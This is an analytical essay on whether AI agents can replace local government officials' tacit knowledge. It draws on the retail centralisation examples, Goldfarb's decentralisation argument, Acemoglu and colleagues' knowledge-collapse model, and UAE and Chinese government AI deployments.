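American retailers centralised long before language models. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer at its headquarters to schedule when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said that managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make one. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite, and central managers decided what each would stock. These examples show that a company can take over decisions its local managers used to make. But biscuits, like Scott's wheat, are much the same everywhere, and a bad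 batch costs little. Retailers also learn of their mistakes quickly when customers go elsewhere, which a township's residents cannot easily do.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could also flow outwards from the centre. Staff at a chain's headquarters know a great deal about marketing and supply that they have never written down, and AI could give a café owner the same abilities. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. If AI spreads as widely as personal computers did, he argues, it could make small businesses more independent. He also questions drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms.

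Applied to a state, Goldfarb's argument would mean that a village clerk could understand the law as well as a ministry's lawyers do, and a farmer could find the clause that forbids the seizure of his land, but neither could necessarily act on that knowledge. A café owner can leave the chain, but a clerk who reads the law differently from the ministry still has to obey. Goldfarb says wide access depends on competition between models and on regulation, and an autocracy can restrict both.

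### From a call centre to a township

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2025 study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond as evidence that software can capture tacit skill. The study used data from a leading company, where AI helped support staff by giving them relevant background on the problem they were handling. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites the same study as a case in which AI improved human decisions instead of replacing human effort.

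A call centre is an unusually good place to collect such skill. Software can study transcripts of the best workers' conversations. Many callers have the same problem, and the company soon finds out whether an answer worked. The staff also have little reason to hide a good solution.

AI might learn to draft an official's letters from his files, but the files would not show why the families in a land dispute listened to him. He may have settled the dispute over dinner with a relative of one of the families, where nobody kept a transcript. If he bent a rule to get the settlement, he has good reason to keep the method to himself. He may not know for a year whether it has held, and the next dispute will involve different families.

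Government call centres are more like the company's. The United Arab Emirates' Ministry of Finance has added generative AI to its call centre. *Ministry of Finance integrates generative AI into Call Centre* (2026), published by the ministry, reports that the centre resolved 97 per cent of inquiries at first contact in the first half of 2026, against a target of 90 per cent. Without the earlier figures, nobody can tell how much AI contributed. The callers had also already decided to ask for help, so the result does not show that AI can find people who stay silent.

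### Asking every household

AI agents could look for those people by calling everyone. In one evening they could phone all the households that a grid worker may need months to visit, ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with last month's. They could also save complete records of the conversations, so the state would lose less local knowledge when a grid worker quit.

An AI agent that reports to the central government might hear things that a local official would not. A tenant is unlikely to accuse the local party secretary in front of a grid worker employed by the neighbourhood committee. She may speak freely to the agent if she believes that only the central government will hear the call, and the government would then get the kind of information that prefectures leave out of their reports.

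A promise that the county will not see her answers may not reassure her, because local police have used a national database to stop petitioners on their way to Beijing. A recording also lasts longer than a neighbour's memory. People will probably hide whatever has got others into trouble, as the law student did when she left her cough off the health-code form. If the answers bring money, some people will exaggerate instead.

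A government could measure part of this effect by randomly assigning households to be interviewed by an AI agent, their usual grid worker or a human stranger. The interviewers would ask about something the government can check, such as unpaid wages, which it can compare with bank records. The best method for wages would be the one that uncovered the most true cases with the fewest false ones. It might not be the best for finding out what people think of the government, because bank records wouldn't show who was lying about that.

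Somebody must also act on the answers. Suppose agents call 200,000 households every month and 2 per cent report something that needs a visit. Fifty officials who each make four visits a day would need 20 working days, about the whole month, to make those 4,000 visits. If 5 per cent of households needed a visit, the officials would fall further behind each month, and people whose problems went unsolved would have less reason to answer the next call. A county that dismissed officials because agents could do the interviews would fall behind sooner.

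Interviews also miss knowledge that an official gains only by doing the job. An official has to bargain with an employer to learn how much the employer can really pay, and has to face a crowd to learn whom it will follow. Even the employer and the crowd may not know beforehand.

### Who would keep the knowledge up to date?

Even a complete record of a township goes out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues built a model of how AI could weaken the renewal of knowledge. In the model, people need both general knowledge and knowledge of their specific problem, as a doctor needs to know about diseases and about the patient. People who study their own problem also add a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a bug and posts the solution online. Accurate AI advice about the specific problem gives them less reason to study, so they add less to general knowledge.

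The model tracks the precision of the shared knowledge, which is higher when the community's estimates are closer to the truth. In simplified notation,

1/K′ = 1/(K + E) + D,

where K is the precision now, E is what people's learning adds, D is how much the world then changes, and K′ is the precision in the next period. If K and E are both 5 and D is 0.1, K′ is also 5, so learning exactly makes up for change. If learning stops, the precision falls to 3.3, then to 2.5, and after eight periods to 1.

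The decline can reinforce itself, because specific facts are less useful to people who lack the general knowledge to interpret them. Acemoglu and colleagues call the end point "knowledge collapse". Once shared knowledge is nearly gone, it keeps shrinking if people reduce their effort to learn by more than 4 per cent when the reward for learning falls by 1 per cent. If effort responds that strongly, sufficiently accurate AI leads to collapse no matter how much the community knew at the start, though moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off.

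*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, although the result depends on it. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension, where knowledge produced by AI prevents a total collapse but human learning still declines. As evidence, the critique cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Programmers do this voluntarily, whereas a county official has to deal with the cases that come in. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), AI should erode knowledge without eliminating it where people have to keep learning, as in professions with compulsory training.

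A total collapse of local knowledge therefore seems unlikely in a county office that keeps its staff, but a gradual loss is plausible. An official who decides land disputes himself also learns which crops are failing and which village heads lie. If he only signs an agent's drafts, he learns less, and at first nobody will notice because the agent's information is current. A few years later, after a new road and several new village heads, the drafts may be out of date.

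AI agents could keep much of this knowledge current by interviewing households, a possibility the basic model leaves out. But someone would still have to notice when the interview questions are out of date. Experienced officials could do that for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a model by Ide in which novices learn less tacit knowledge from experts when firms automate entry-level work. Similarly, a state that automates its clerks' work may have nobody in twenty years with the experience to supervise the agents.

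Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting the accuracy of AI advice so that people keep learning. That would be hard to justify to a widow whose pension was wrong because of the limit. A government could instead have officials decide one case in ten before they see the agent's advice, which would keep them in practice and reveal some of the agent's mistakes. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better pooling of what people learn always helps. One way to do this is China's rule that agencies must revise a discretion benchmark after allowing a departure from it.

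A single national system could make learning worse even if people kept contributing. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI system that trains on people's beliefs while people learn from its answers (*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, 2026). In their model, replacing specialised local systems with one global system worsens learning about at least one topic. A national system might therefore improve officials' understanding of wage disputes but make them worse at judging irrigation. The result is theoretical, but it gives a large country a reason to keep some separate regional models.

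### What governments had deployed by late 2026

The UAE, a federation of seven monarchies without political parties, has the most ambitious plans. In April 2026 its government announced that half of its sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister as promising "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government also said it would judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopted the technology.

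The first federal agents were more modest in scope. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes four: a procurement agent that helps purchasing teams find suppliers, a tax agent that checks data for auditors, a customer-service agent that looks up information for staff, and a technical-support agent. In August an official described the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The cabinet also has an advisory system, which Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* describes as a way to strengthen government decisions.

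Abu Dhabi, the UAE's largest emirate, aims to automate all its government processes by 2027, according to the UAE Government's *AI-enabled digital transformation via PPPP*. So far it has mostly given its officials new tools, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which 35,000 of them had received by July 2026 (Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement, 2026). But its services app, TAMM, also renews licences and handles medical appointments without the user asking, according to Eye of Riyadh. That replaces some clerical work, but renewing a licence requires no local knowledge because the renewal date is already in a database.

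In China, the language models that help to sort calls to some city hotlines have a similar supporting role.

These systems therefore mostly advise officials or take over routine steps, and do not yet test whether a government can work without local staff. The UAE could become such a test, since its cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents and a shared platform called FedAI in November 2026. According to Gokulan in *UAE's next AI leap*, the targets include training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time government operations take by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 per cent. Speed is easy to measure, but a ministry could meet the quality target by choosing a convenient measure, much as Chinese grid workers met their quotas with trivial reports. Ministers who have to show rapid adoption also have little reason to report that an agent has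 missed something an experienced official would have known.
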